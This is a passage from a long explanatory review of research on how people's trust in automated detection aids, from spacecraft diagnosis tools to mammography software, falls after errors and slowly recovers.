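Clarity has a value that a mean bid can hide. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, an economic model published in 2026, compares a user who relies on an AI for every task with one who can tell in advance where it is reliable. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) sets the benefit of relying on the AI for a task x at

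U(x) = 1 − σ²(x)/q

where σ²(x) is the AI's uncertainty about that task, q is the most uncertainty at which relying on it is still worthwhile, and doing without the AI is worth zero. The informed user relies on it only when σ²(x) is no greater than q. If U is 0.6 on half of the tasks and −0.4 on the other half, relying on the AI throughout is worth 0.1 per task on average, and relying on it selectively is worth 0.3.

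Someone who had learned where the diagram tool failed could have bid selectively in the same way. A person who saw it fail on simple diagrams might bid 10 cents on simple sketches and 40 on complex ones, while a person who saw it fail on complex diagrams might do the reverse. With equal numbers of simple and complex sketches, both would average 25 cents, even though they relied on the tool for opposite kinds of sketches. The eight sketches included two easier ones, four of medium difficulty and two harder ones, so an average across all of them could hide this difference.

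Anthis and colleagues propose an experiment that varies the clarity of the error pattern as well as difficulty. Errors could follow something inconspicuous, such as unusual characters in the labels, or occur at random, and some participants could receive a description of the pattern. The researchers expect an unclear pattern to reduce use of the aid more than a misaligned one.

### What a detection experiment would have to hold constant

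Settling the question for detection would require an experiment in which participants search images with an aid. The experimenter could sort photographs into easy and hard ones in advance, as in the sentence experiment. During a learning stage, one aid would make ten errors on easy photographs and another would make ten on hard ones.

The two aids should make the same numbers of misses and false alarms, at the same points in the session, and their errors should be equally serious. If an aid missed a tank that was both in the open and the nearest threat, a drop in trust could be due to either the easiness of the case or the severity of the error. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people 14 images each, with at most one false alarm. The participants acted as military operators or social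 media moderators. The researchers found that the severity of the error and its position in the sequence both affected trust.

Half of each group should learn the correct answer after every photograph, and the other half should not. Comparing the halves would separate the effect of noticing more errors from the effect of giving each error more weight.

In a final stage, all participants should see the same new photographs with the same answers from the aid, so that any difference in behaviour comes from what they saw earlier. The experimenter should count agreement with the aid separately for easy and hard photographs, because the two main explanations predict opposite behaviour on the hard ones. Someone who assumes that photographs hard for people are also hard for the aid will follow it less on hard photographs after seeing it fail on easy ones. Someone who has learned the aid's pattern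 of errors will follow it more on hard photographs, because it has always been right on them.

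## First failures and the slow return of trust

Most of the experiments on easy errors measured people's opinion or use of an aid soon after it failed. An analyst who sees a detector miss a tank on open ground may keep using it for months, so it also matters how long the loss of trust lasts. Researchers have studied this mainly with simulated control rooms and simple recognition tasks, where they can ask about trust repeatedly as an aid succeeds and fails.

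The phrase "first-failure effect" has two meanings. The first is about performance. After an aid has worked well for a while, its user may stop checking it properly and so handle its first failure badly. The second is about trust, which tends to fall further after an aid's first failure than after later ones. Both can happen to the same analyst in one afternoon. For example, the analyst skims an image because the detector has drawn no box on it, and fails to report a tank. When a colleague points the tank out, the analyst's trust in the detector drops sharply, perhaps too far.

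### A wrong diagnosis on a simulated spacecraft

In a Berlin experiment that measured both effects, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010, *Misuse of automation*) had 88 engineering students look after the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. When something broke, such as a valve, an alarm came on and an aid called AFIRA diagnosed the cause. If the student confirmed the diagnosis, AFIRA also made the repair. Students could check a diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and other readings, but each click showed one reading for ten seconds. They also had two small side tasks. The experimenters had trained them to diagnose faults without AFIRA, and warned them that it was not perfect and that they should check every diagnosis.

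The session ended with a wrong diagnosis for everyone. The students differed in what they had seen AFIRA do before that.

| AFIRA's record before the final wrong diagnosis | Students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| 5 correct | 6 of 22 |
| 20 correct | 3 of 22 |
| 1 wrong, then 5 correct | 0 of 22 |
| 1 wrong, then 20 correct | 2 of 22 |

Nine of the 44 students who had never seen AFIRA fail accepted its wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had seen it fail. Reichenbach and colleagues report the difference as significant, but with only 11 such mistakes the result is borderline, and an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.05.

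The students who had seen an early failure also checked more. Among students who worked through 20 correct diagnoses, those with an early failure looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, and the others looked at 92.0%. The gap lasted all session. Despite the extra checking, the two groups took about equally long to confirm or reject a diagnosis.

Fewer students accepted the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after five, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance. The table therefore gives no support for the idea that people grow more careless with every correct answer, making the first failure more dangerous after a long run of successes.

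Not checking is only half of the explanation. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) gives a longer account of the same experiment and looks at the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six had skipped readings they needed, but the other five had opened every necessary reading. When the experimenters stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had shown, four of these five got it wrong. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted AFIRA's diagnosis, but the flow had been much lower. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". An instruction to look at every image may do less than a supervisor hopes, because analysts can look at an unmarked image and see what the missing box led them to expect.

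The students also rated their trust in AFIRA on a ten-point scale before each half-hour block and at the end. Those who had not seen it fail trusted it more and more over the first three blocks. After the failure at the end, their trust dropped sharply, to slightly below where it had started. Those who saw an early failure lost trust at once and regained it slowly, but never caught up with the others. The failure at the end lowered their trust again, but by less than a first failure did.

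The second drop may have been smaller because students who had already seen a failure had less trust left to lose and knew that AFIRA sometimes got things wrong. They therefore learned less from the same failure than the other students did. Anyone who learns sensibly from experience would show a first-failure effect of this kind, so it is not by itself evidence for a perfect automation schema.

Manzey and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one early failure. That figure is uncertain because the last rating before the second failure came after 15 correct diagnoses. The students also didn't rate AFIRA again until it had made five correct diagnoses, so it is unknown how far their trust fell right after the early failure.

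The students who had seen the early failure kept checking nearly everything even as their trust recovered. Manzey and colleagues conclude that a failure has a more lasting effect on behaviour than on trust. In this experiment that was a good thing, because the students kept using AFIRA's diagnoses even when they trusted it less, and verified them more thoroughly. An analyst who sees an aid miss something obvious can hardly do better than to search unmarked images more carefully while still looking at every box.

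### The pasteurisation plant

Much of this research goes back to an experiment that John Lee and Neville Moray published in 1992. Participants ran a simulated plant for pasteurising orange juice. They could set each of two pumps and a heater to automatic or manual control, and they rated their trust in the system after every trial. They completed 60 trials over three days, including ten for training.

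One of the pumps sometimes delivered the wrong flow. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, place the faults on trials 26 and 40. Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024) report in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* that the pump failed for a single trial on one day and on every trial of another. The faults also varied in size. According to the summary by Spain (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust*, participants lost trust in proportion to the size of the fault, and their trust did not return immediately after severe faults.

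Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the ratings. With T for trust (on a scale from 1 to 10), F for the size of the fault and P for the plant's performance (as a percentage of the best possible), it reads

T(t) = 0.570 T(t−1) − 0.740 F(t) + 0.296 F(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.013 P(t−1)

where t is the current trial and t−1 the one before. F takes the values 1 to 4 for faults of 15%, 20%, 30% and 35%. The coefficient 0.570 gives trust its memory, because 57% of any disturbance carries over to the next trial.

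If the pump has the largest fault for one trial and the plant's performance falls by 20 percentage points on that trial only, trust is 4.2 points lower than it would have been on that trial, about 1 point lower on the next, and 0.5 and 0.3 points lower on the two after that. Trust recovers most of the loss after one good trial and the rest over several more. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), the doctoral thesis that grew out of the same work, also describes the effects of faults as spread over several trials.

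If the fault never goes away and performance stays the same, the equation lowers trust by 3.0 points at first and by 4.1 points in the long run. Lee and See distinguish acute failures, after which the machine works as before, from chronic ones, such as a software bug. Trust falls and then recovers after an acute failure. During a chronic one, it falls until real operators understand the fault and learn to work around it, which the equation cannot represent. A detector that misses every vehicle in snow has a chronic failure.

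The equation has other limits. It subtracts the same amount for a given fault whether the fault is the first or the fifth, so it has no first-failure effect. Taken literally, it also predicts that trust settles at 11.4 on a ten-point scale when the plant runs perfectly.

Participants in the plant experiments rarely changed how they divided the work between themselves and the automatic controllers, even as their trust ratings rose and fell. Lee's later experiments with the plant help to explain why. Operators compared their trust in a controller with their confidence in running that part of the plant by hand, so a person who had lost some trust in a pump might still prefer it to manual control. A model that combined trust, self-confidence and individual habits accounted for between 61% and 87% of the variation in their use of the controllers. In the thesis, operators also monitored automation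 more often when they distrusted it, which agrees with the Berlin students' extra checking.

According to Lee and See, a fault in one automatic pump controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently. In the 2006 experiments on easy errors, by contrast, distrust spread from the easy trials to the difficult ones. These findings are compatible, since the easy and difficult trials used the same aid, while the pumps had separate controllers. An analyst probably thinks of a detector as one thing, even if its performance over desert is largely unrelated to its performance over forest.

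Operators' trust in the plant did not fully recover when its reliability improved. Lee and See suggest this was because operators who had switched to manual control could not see how well the automatic pump controller worked, so they got no evidence that the fault had gone. A detector, by contrast, can keep marking images while the analyst searches them unaided. The analyst can learn that it has improved just by leaving it switched on and looking at its marks now and then.

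### How many successes make up for a failure

A toy rule illustrates how trust can fall quickly and return slowly. Suppose trust runs from 0 to 1, each failure cuts it by 30%, and each success closes 5% of the gap between current trust and full trust. One failure lowers an analyst's trust from 0.85 to 0.595. Ten successes then raise it to about 0.76, and it takes 20 to reach 0.85 again.

The rule also determines how much the analyst will trust an aid in the long run. If the aid is right with probability r, trust stops drifting when the average gain equals the average loss:

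0.05 r (1 − T) = 0.30 (1 − r) T

For an aid with 90% reliability, T is 0.60, but it would be 0.90 if the two percentages in the rule were equal. So someone who reacts more strongly to failures than to successes will undervalue an imperfect aid, however long they work with it.

Yang and colleagues collected the data needed to judge how realistic this is. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures and then, in each of 40 trials, said which of two pictures they had seen before. They first answered alone, then saw the recommendation of an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and gave a final answer. After learning whether that answer was correct, they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. Because there were only two possible answers, the feedback always showed whether the aid had been right as well.

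| Participant's own answer | Aid's recommendation | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

It took about three successes to make up for one failure. After the last trial, average trust was 57 for the 70% aid, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid. These averages were somewhat below the aids' true reliability but well above the 28, 40 and 60 that the toy rule would have given.

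The gap between three successes here and about 20 in Berlin is large. The recognition aid failed at least four times in 40 trials, and the experimenters had said it was imperfect, so participants presumably got used to its failures. AFIRA, by contrast, failed only once in two hours of work, early on. The averages in the table also pool first failures with later ones, so milder reactions to later failures could hide a severe reaction to the first.

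### Slow recovery without overreaction

*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) replaces the linear equation with a Bayesian model, in which trust at any moment follows a Beta distribution. In plain terms, the person keeps a weighted tally of successes (a) and failures (b), and average trust is a/(a + b). A success adds s to a, and a failure adds f to b. If trust was T before a failure, the number of successes needed to bring it back to T is

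n = (f/s) × T/(1 − T)

Someone who gives failures and successes equal weight (f = s) and has a trust of 0.95 will need 19 successes to recover from one failure. This is rational, because an aid that is right 95% of the time is right 19 times for each error. Recovery should take longer for people whose trust was higher. The Berlin students' slow recovery is therefore only weak evidence that they overreacted.

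The tally also changes more slowly as it grows. The table compares the toy rule with three versions of the tally, all starting from a trust of 0.85.

| Rule | Trust after one failure | Successes needed to return to 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Toy rule | 0.60 | 20 |
| Tally of 20 cases, a failure counts the same as a success | 0.81 | 6 |
| Tally of 20 cases, a failure counts three times as much | 0.74 | 17 |
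| Tally of 100 cases, a failure counts three times as much | 0.83 | 17 |

The same failure lowers a person's trust by 11 points after 20 cases with the aid, but by only about 2 points after 100. An aid's first failure usually comes early, when the person has seen few cases, so it will tend to lower trust the most even if it is no more surprising than the next one.

One of the Berlin results does suggest that a failure weighed heavily. After 20 correct diagnoses, a single wrong one left students' trust slightly below its starting level. If their trust had started at 0.8, the failure would need at least five times the weight of a success to produce that drop. This estimate is rough because it treats a rating on a ten-point scale as a probability. The drop could also come from how recent the failure was. Sanchez found with the simulated farm vehicle that people give more weight to recent errors,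 whereas a simple tally weights all errors equally.

The Bayesian model predicted the trust ratings of 39 participants better than two linear models, one of them a version of Lee and Moray's equation. One reason, according to the paper, is that people's trust settles as they gain experience with a machine, which a linear model cannot reproduce. Also according to the paper, the linear models can predict trust beyond the ends of the scale, as the pasteurisation equation does for a perfect plant.

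Researchers still use simpler models. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) fits models to the trust of people supervising an autonomous system, for the group as a whole and for each person separately, and concludes that a first-order model, in which the effect of an event fades at a single rate, is a reasonable approximation. In Lee and Moray's equation, the effect of a fault fades in much the same way.

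How much earlier trials affect trust seems to depend on whether people have seen the aid's performance change. Dekarske and colleagues had 80 people search a grid for odd circles together with software agents that reported 20%, 50% or 100% of the circles they found. For some participants the agents' ability changed from trial to trial, and for others it stayed the same for 21 trials at a time. A model that took earlier trials into account predicted the next trust rating better than one that did not. The improvement was clearest for people whose agents kept changing, but even for them it was only moderate. Much of the moment-to-moment variation in trust remains unexplained, so a supervisor could not use a model of this kind to predict when a particular analyst will regain trust after a particular miss.

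### Giving up on an algorithm

People who have a choice may abandon a system rather than slowly regain trust in it. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked participants to choose whether to bet money on the forecasts of a statistical algorithm or those of a person. Participants had first watched the algorithm make forecasts, the person make them, both, or neither. Those who had watched the algorithm had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the person. The researchers concluded that people lose confidence more quickly in an algorithm than in a human who makes the same mistake.

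This closely resembles the behaviour of the Fort Sill students who chose not to let the contrast detector's answers determine their cafeteria coupons. It also has the same limitation as evidence about recovery, because participants made only one choice after watching the errors. The experiments show that seeing errors can put people off a better forecaster, but not whether another 20 good forecasts would have led them to choose it again.

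The kind of error may affect how long recovery takes. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), Shehzaad Dhuliawala and colleagues tested this with a game in which people bet on an AI's answers after seeing how confident it was in each. Even a few wrong answers given with high confidence damaged people's trust and their results in the game, and recovery was very slow. Many detectors show a confidence score beside each box, so they can make high-confidence errors too. If a detector labels a barn as a tank with a score of 0.98, the analyst has a reason to doubt every other 0.98, including those on real tanks.

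Confident errors and errors on easy cases both contradict what the user had good reason to expect, but confidence and easiness are separate properties. A detector can be very confident when it misidentifies a decoy that would fool anyone, or barely confident when it misidentifies a box on an empty road. The betting experiment varied the AI's displayed confidence but not how easy the questions were for people, so it doesn't show what effect that would have had.

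### Recovery after easy errors

The pasteurisation and Berlin experiments did not vary how easy the failed cases were either. Lee and Moray varied the size of the fault, which is closer to severity. In the Berlin experiments, the wrong diagnoses came at fixed points in the session, and the experimenters compared people with different histories.

Lee and See cite an experiment that comes closer, in which a navigation aid's errors lowered drivers' trust and reliance more in a city they knew than in one they did not. Lee and See attribute this to the drivers' greater confidence in a familiar city. Drivers who know the streets can also recognise a wrong turning at once, while a visitor may never find out. As with the sentences about jackets and laptops, the drivers may have noticed more of the errors in the familiar city.

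Yang and colleagues' data avoid that problem because every participant learned of every failure. The researchers also recorded whether the participant had got each trial right alone, a rough stand-in for an easy case. They expected trust to fall more after a failure when the participant had been right, and compared two of the patterns in their table. Trust fell by 5.0 points when a participant who had been right ended up wrong, and by 4.2 when the participant had been wrong all along (p = 0.07). But in the first pattern the participant had given up a correct answer because of the aid, which is a good reason to resent it whether the trial was easy or hard.

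When participants were right alone and ignored the aid's bad advice, their trust fell by only 3.7 points, the smallest drop of the three. The average drop across the two cases in which participants had been right was about 4.3, almost the same as the 4.2 for those who had been wrong. This comparison is crude, partly because many right answers in a choice between two pictures are lucky guesses. Still, there is little sign here that trust fell further after failures on trials people could manage alone. Trust fell most when the failure did harm. This matters for detection because an analyst who sees a tank in plain view will report it whether or not the aid has drawn a box around it.

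None of these experiments compares how fast trust returns after easy and hard errors. If it returned more slowly after easy ones, there would be two possible reasons. One is that easy errors lower trust more, so there is more to regain. In the earlier example of a sound and a poor aid, someone whose belief fell from 80% to 29% after an easy failure needed 12 successes on easy cases to return to 80%. After a hard failure, which lowers belief only to 67%, four are enough. From any given level of belief, recovery is equally fast after either kind of failure, because Bayes' rule uses only the current belief and the new evidence.

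The other possible reason is that later successes restore trust more slowly after an easy error, perhaps because some analysts go on telling the story of the missed tank for years. To test this, an experimenter would have to compare people whose trust fell to the same level after different errors. In the same example, three hard failures lower belief from 80% to 33%, close to the 29% that follows one easy failure. If people who had seen three hard failures regained their trust faster than people who had seen one easy failure, the easy error would have had a lasting effect beyond the initial drop in trust. The experimenter would need ratings after every case and a record of how carefully people checked, because the Berlin students' checking and trust diverged.

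In Yang and colleagues' study, trust rose by 1.9 points when the aid corrected a participant's wrong answer and by 1.2 when it agreed with a right one. An analyst working without feedback can also be corrected, if a box makes them look again at a patch of netting and they find a tank under it. A detector that has missed something obvious may therefore regain trust sooner on difficult images, where it can show analysts targets they had overlooked, than on easy images, where it only confirms what they have already seen.

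## Radar images, baggage X-rays and mammograms

People who search images for a living see thousands of them, many much harder to read than ordinary photographs. If errors on easy cases generally reduce trust in detection aids, they should also do so with realistic images and practised observers. Few of the relevant studies used both, and most varied something related to how easy the aid's missed or misjudged cases were, rather than easiness itself.

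### Simulated radar images

Synthetic aperture radar builds a detailed picture of the ground from radar echoes collected along an aircraft's flight path. It works at night and through cloud, but the pictures are grainy. In a study by Spain, 115 undergraduates at Old Dominion University in Virginia searched simulated radar images for enemy vehicles and soldiers. Enemies always faced left and friendly vehicles and soldiers faced right. Each image stayed on the screen for one second. Half the images were fairly clear, and Spain doubled the noise in the others. He discarded the data of nine students who gave the same answer every time.

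Of the remaining students, 26 worked without an aid. Another 40 used "Contrast Detector", described to them as a relatively ineffective product of a small technical college. The last 40 used "Super Contrast Detector", described as the work of the nation's top military research firm. The two aids were identical except for their descriptions. On three quarters of the images, the aid reported that a target could be present, with 25%, 50% or 75% confidence, and these percentages matched how often a target was there. It gave no advice on the other images. Students learned after each answer whether they had been right.

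| Aid's stated confidence | Share of images students called "target present" | Students' false-alarm rate | Average trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 36% | 36% | 2.49 |
| 50% | 54% | 48% | 2.57 |
| 75% | 75% | 63% | 3.07 |

A confidence of 25% was as useful as one of 75%, because three in four images rated 25% had no target. Yet students trusted the 25% rating least. Spain thinks they read a low number as a sign of a poor diagnosis, and suggests that the aid could have reported 75% confidence that no target was present.

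Students followed the "expert" aid more than the "novice" one, especially on noisy images. When the expert was 75% confident about a noisy image, students answered "present" 82% of the time, which was still following the aid too little. Their d′ on noisy images was about zero, so they were close to guessing. Someone who can see nothing in the picture should answer "present" every time the aid is 75% confident, which gives 75% correct answers. Answering "present" on only 75% of those images gives 62.5%. Spain takes 75% as the ideal, so he calls the students' 82% over-compliance. They did over-comply when the expert was 25% confident, answering "present" to 41% of its noisy images when they should have answered "absent" to all of them.

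The rise in false alarms with stated confidence also partly reflects good use of the aid, since observers should lower their criterion for reporting a target when one is likely.

Spain found that the aid did not improve sensitivity, with a d′ of 0.29 for students who had it and 0.31 for those who did not. He appears to have calculated d′ separately at each of the aid's confidence levels and then averaged the results. This hides most of the benefit, because within one level the aid gives the same advice on every image. Pooling the three levels using his group averages gives a d′ of roughly 0.55 and about 61% right answers, a small improvement on the figure of about 56% for students without an aid. Students could have been right 67% of the time without looking at the images, by answering "present" at 75% and "absent" at 25% and guessing at 50%.

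In Spain's study, students' trust in the aid fell over the session when the images were clear. At 75% confidence, for example, their average trust rating was 3.21 in the first third of the images and 3.02 in the last third. Trust did not show this pattern on noisy images. Spain suggests that students noticed more of the aid's errors when the images were clear, and cites Madhavan and colleagues' finding that easy errors undermine trust.

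This is weak support for that finding. Spain varied image quality, not which images the aid got wrong. The aid also made no errors in the usual sense, since its stated confidence matched how often targets appeared, though a student who saw a tank beside "25%" might well have counted that as a miss. Even the clear images were hard, and students were right only about 62% of the time. Students could also work out the truth from the feedback after every image, clear or noisy, so they did not need to spot the aid's errors themselves. Trust may have fallen on clear images because students got better at them and needed the aid less.

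### Marked tanks and the 70% threshold

A commonly quoted threshold for a useful aid is about 70% reliability, below which it may do more harm than good. Wickens and Colcombe put the threshold at about 75%, or a d′ of 1.35, and add that people may keep depending on a less reliable aid even when they would do better to ignore it. They also note that dependence may vary with how obvious the aid's errors are.

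In the doctoral dissertation *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, Monfort (2017) points out that the 70% figure is an average over very different studies. Monfort found that the threshold for military vehicles varied with the type of error, the distance to the target, the measure of performance, and whether the observer had to find a vehicle or identify its type.

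This is partly because no single reliability percentage can separate useful aids from harmful ones. If 10 images in 100 contain a tank, an aid that never marks anything is 90% reliable but useless. If 50 in 100 do, an aid that is only 70% reliable can be useful if all its marks are right.

A later experiment for the US Army's night vision laboratory at Fort Belvoir tested this with augmented reality, which places digital symbols over what a soldier sees. In *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) had 83 students and 57 online workers click on tanks in computer-generated grassland. The researchers justified not using soldiers by saying the task was simple. The aid put a tank icon above objects it classed as tanks. For some participants it missed tanks, and for others it marked houses as tanks. Its reliability varied from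 25% to 100% between blocks of nine scenes, and each participant also searched nine scenes without it.

The aid that missed tanks never made people less accurate than they were alone, even when it missed three quarters of them. The aid that marked houses made people miss more tanks than they did alone, even when it made relatively few errors, and the harm was greater for distant tanks. Overall, people using the aid that marked houses were more than four times as likely to miss a tank as people using the other aid. The 70% threshold is therefore too strict for the aid that missed tanks and too lenient for the aid that marked houses.

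This result is odd because the aid that marked houses also marked every tank, so a user could have found all the tanks by checking only the icons. Monfort and colleagues think the clutter overwhelmed people, who gave up and searched less carefully. As evidence, they report that people spent less time on each scene as false alarms increased and more time as misses increased.

Some of the difference between the groups may come from the number of tanks. Each block had 36 objects that the aid got right or wrong. At 25% reliability, the group with misses had 36 tanks to find, nine of them marked, while the group with false alarms had nine tanks and 27 marked houses. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, and they need less time to click on nine tanks than on 36. The researchers could have ruled this out by keeping 36 tanks in every block and adding marked houses. With most real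 detectors, though, targets are rare and there are many false marks.

Trust ratings did not reflect the harm, since they were about the same for both kinds of error. Participants never trusted either aid more than themselves, even when it made no errors. A soldier who is allowed to make the detector more sensitive could therefore lower their own accuracy without noticing.

The experiment also came close to testing errors on easy cases, since an icon on a nearby house is easier to reject than one on a distant house. But participants rated their trust only after each block, which mixed near and far objects, so the ratings cannot show whether near or far errors reduced trust more. Monfort and colleagues suggest that if an aid is not reliable enough at long range, designers could have it mark only closer targets and leave the distant ones to the soldier. The aid would then make all its errors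 on the targets that people find easiest and need the least help with. If Madhavan and colleagues are right, those errors reduce trust the most.

### Baggage screening and coloured dots

Airport screeners look for weapons in X-ray images of luggage, and some experiments simulate this work with an automated aid. In one that Spain describes, Merritt and Ilgen (2008) told some participants that an imperfect luggage detector was accurate and dependable, and told others that it was inaccurate and prone to breakdowns. People used the detector more if they trusted it more, and their trust depended more on their beliefs about it than on its actual characteristics. The "expert" radar aid had a similar advantage, but changing how an aid is described doesn't test how people react when a trusted aid misses a gun in plain view.

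It is hard to work out how well a person with an aid should do at screening luggage, because both may do poorly on the same bags. Bartlett and McCarley avoided this problem by using abstract images in three experiments with 113 people from Flinders University in Australia. Participants saw squares filled with blue and orange dots and had to say which colour dominated. Each dot had a 52% chance of being blue in a mostly blue square and a 48% chance in a mostly orange one. An aid with a d′ of 3 helped participants on half of the main trials. The researchers told them that the aid was right 93% of the time and, after every trial, whether their own answer was correct.

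If two observers judge independently and combine their evidence perfectly, their joint sensitivity is

d′ = √(d′₁² + d′₂²)

A person with a d′ of 2 and an aid with a d′ of 3 could together reach a d′ of 3.6. The table gives rounded figures for the first experiment.

| Who decides | d′ | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 2.0 | 84% |
| Person with the aid | 2.6 | 90% |
| Aid alone | 3.0 | 93% |
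| Best possible combination | 3.6 | 96% |

The aid raised people's d′ by 0.48 to 0.58 in the three experiments, but their scores were still about 1.0 below what the best combination of their judgments and the aid's would have achieved. They were also 0.24 to 0.37 below the result of a much simpler strategy, letting either the person or the aid, whichever was more sensitive, decide every time. Most people would have done better by copying the aid's answers.

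People can reach the full 3.6 only if they know how strong the aid's evidence is on each trial. In the first and third experiments, the aid showed this strength as a number, such as "Orange 2.14". In the second, it gave only the colour, and people did just as well, so they seem to have made little use of the numbers. Awarding and deducting points in the third experiment also made little difference.

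Someone who knows only the colour can still do well by moving their decision criterion. By the rule used earlier for the Fort Sill experiments, a person with a d′ of 2 should shift it by ln(0.93/0.07)/2, or about 1.3, in the direction of the aid's answer. Their criteria after "orange" and after "blue" should then be about 2.6 apart. The observed gap was about 1.3 in all three experiments, so people gave the aid's answer about half the weight they should have.

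People's sensitivity was close to what they would have achieved by accepting the aid's answer on a random 93% of trials and using their own on the rest. But their criteria did not fit that strategy, so they probably were not using it.

*Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, which used an aid of the same sensitivity, found that people combined their judgement with the aid's much less efficiently than pairs of people combined theirs. It interprets this as strong disuse of the aid.

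The shortfall is hard to attribute to ignorance of the aid's reliability or to errors on easy cases. Participants knew how reliable the aid was, and its errors were unrelated to what they could see in the squares. All the squares were about equally hard, so no error was like missing a tank on open ground. An aid that makes errors on easy cases would start from this low level of use, so those errors might reduce its use by less than an experiment that begins with full reliance would suggest.

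### Mammograms and false prompts

In breast cancer screening, specialists called readers examine breast X-rays and decide which women to recall for further tests. From around 2000, some readers used computer-aided detection, software that puts a prompt on any feature that might be cancer. The prompt is meant only to draw the reader's attention, and the reader decides what the feature is.

Researchers at City University London studied expert readers using such a tool and found that it reduced some readers' errors on some cases but increased other readers' errors on other cases. Earlier studies had looked at averages and concluded that the software either helped or made no difference. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) reviews the City University study together with experiments from other fields.

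Most prompts were false, and many were easy errors that readers could recognize as false. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that when a correct prompt appears in a cluster of obviously false ones, the reader may conclude that none of the prompts on that image is related to cancer, and so miss a cancer that the software found. The City University researchers found evidence that readers could make worse decisions with the tool even when its advice was right.

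Readers also learn from the absence of a prompt. Suppose 8 women in 1,000 have cancer, and the software prompts 7 of the 8 cancers but also puts a false prompt on half of the healthy women's images. Cancer is then present in 7 of the 503 women with prompts (1.4%) and 1 of the 497 women without. A reader who takes the absence of a prompt as a sign of health is almost always right, and may reasonably search those images less carefully.

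Suppose a reader working alone would find 80% of the cancers. With the software, the reader would find 90% of prompted cancers if they took the prompts seriously. On images without a prompt, they would find 80% of cancers if they searched carefully and 30% if they skimmed.

| How the reader uses the software | Cancers found, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| No software | 6.4 |
| Takes prompts seriously and searches every image | 7.1 |
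| Takes prompts seriously and skims images without one | 6.6 |
| Ignores prompts and skims images without one | 5.9 |

The reader in the bottom row distrusts the software's prompts but relies on the absence of them, and does worse than with no software. This could explain why the City University researchers found signs of over-reliance in readers who said they did not trust the tool. A general trust rating would not reveal this pattern, because the reader's answer depends on whether they are thinking of the prompts or of the images without prompts.

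Alberdi and colleagues describe another way that careful readers can miss cancers. Because a screening programme can recall only a limited number of women, readers who expect the software to catch what they overlook may stop recalling women with doubtful features unless the software also prompts them. These readers may find more cancers overall but miss some that they would have caught alone.

Better software would change these incentives. If an AI reader still found 7 of the 8 cancers but put false prompts on only 5% of the healthy women, about 12% of its prompts would be right instead of 1.4%, so readers would have a much better reason to look closely at each one. But only about 1 in 940 women without a prompt would have cancer, so readers would be more tempted to skim those images. Results from the older prompting tools are therefore a poor guide to how often readers will dismiss a modern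 system's marks, but a better guide to the risk of trusting it when it marks nothing.

The mammography work involved real experts and real images, but it did not compare tools that made obvious errors with tools that made the same number of subtle errors. The prompts that readers learned to ignore were both obviously false and extremely common, and either trait alone could explain why readers ignored them.

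### How professionals differ from students

Professionals make many of the same mistakes as students. Alberdi and colleagues describe an experiment in which pilots in a simulated cockpit failed to act when an automated aid gave no warning, and followed the aid when it was wrong. In a later experiment, students doing a similar monitoring task made the same two kinds of error. Many followed the aid even though they had other instruments that the experimenters had told them were always right.

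Both the mammogram readers and the students in Spain's study also relied more on the aid when images were hard to read, which is when they were least able to check it. The City University researchers found that readers relied on the software more for cancers that were difficult to detect, even if they did not trust it. Spain's students relied most on the "expert" aid when they could make out almost nothing.

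The clearest differences between students and professionals come from the job rather than from skill. A student who reports a target that is not there loses a point, while a mammogram reader who recalls too many healthy women overloads the clinic. Professionals also work under rules about when to follow an aid. Pilots must treat every alert from their collision-avoidance system as genuine, even if earlier alerts were false. The mammogram readers were not allowed to cancel a recall just because the software had not marked the feature. An obvious error may therefore lower a pilot's trust in an alarm without changing how the pilot responds to the next alert.

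Professionals may also learn more than students from an aid's errors. Radiologists want to know why each prompt is there, which takes time but could teach them what kinds of harmless tissue the software marks by mistake. They could then discount those prompts and still take the others seriously. Students who see an image for one second have little chance to learn this.

According to Alberdi and colleagues, experts also have firm views about which tasks they are good at. Like the operators of the pasteurisation plant, they rely on a tool more where they trust it more than themselves. Two readers with different strengths could therefore react to the same false prompt in opposite ways. If a tool helped half the readers find five more cancers in every hundred and made the other half miss five more, the average effect would be zero. Averaging could also hide an effect in an experiment on easy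 errors with a few professionals, unless the researchers also reported each person's results.

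## Judging a military detector already in use

Unlike the experimenters, an analyst whose detector is already in service can't control which vehicles it misses and seldom learns what was really in an image. The evidence for judging the detector is therefore limited to a few published figures, some accounts from other users, and whatever errors the analyst happens to notice.

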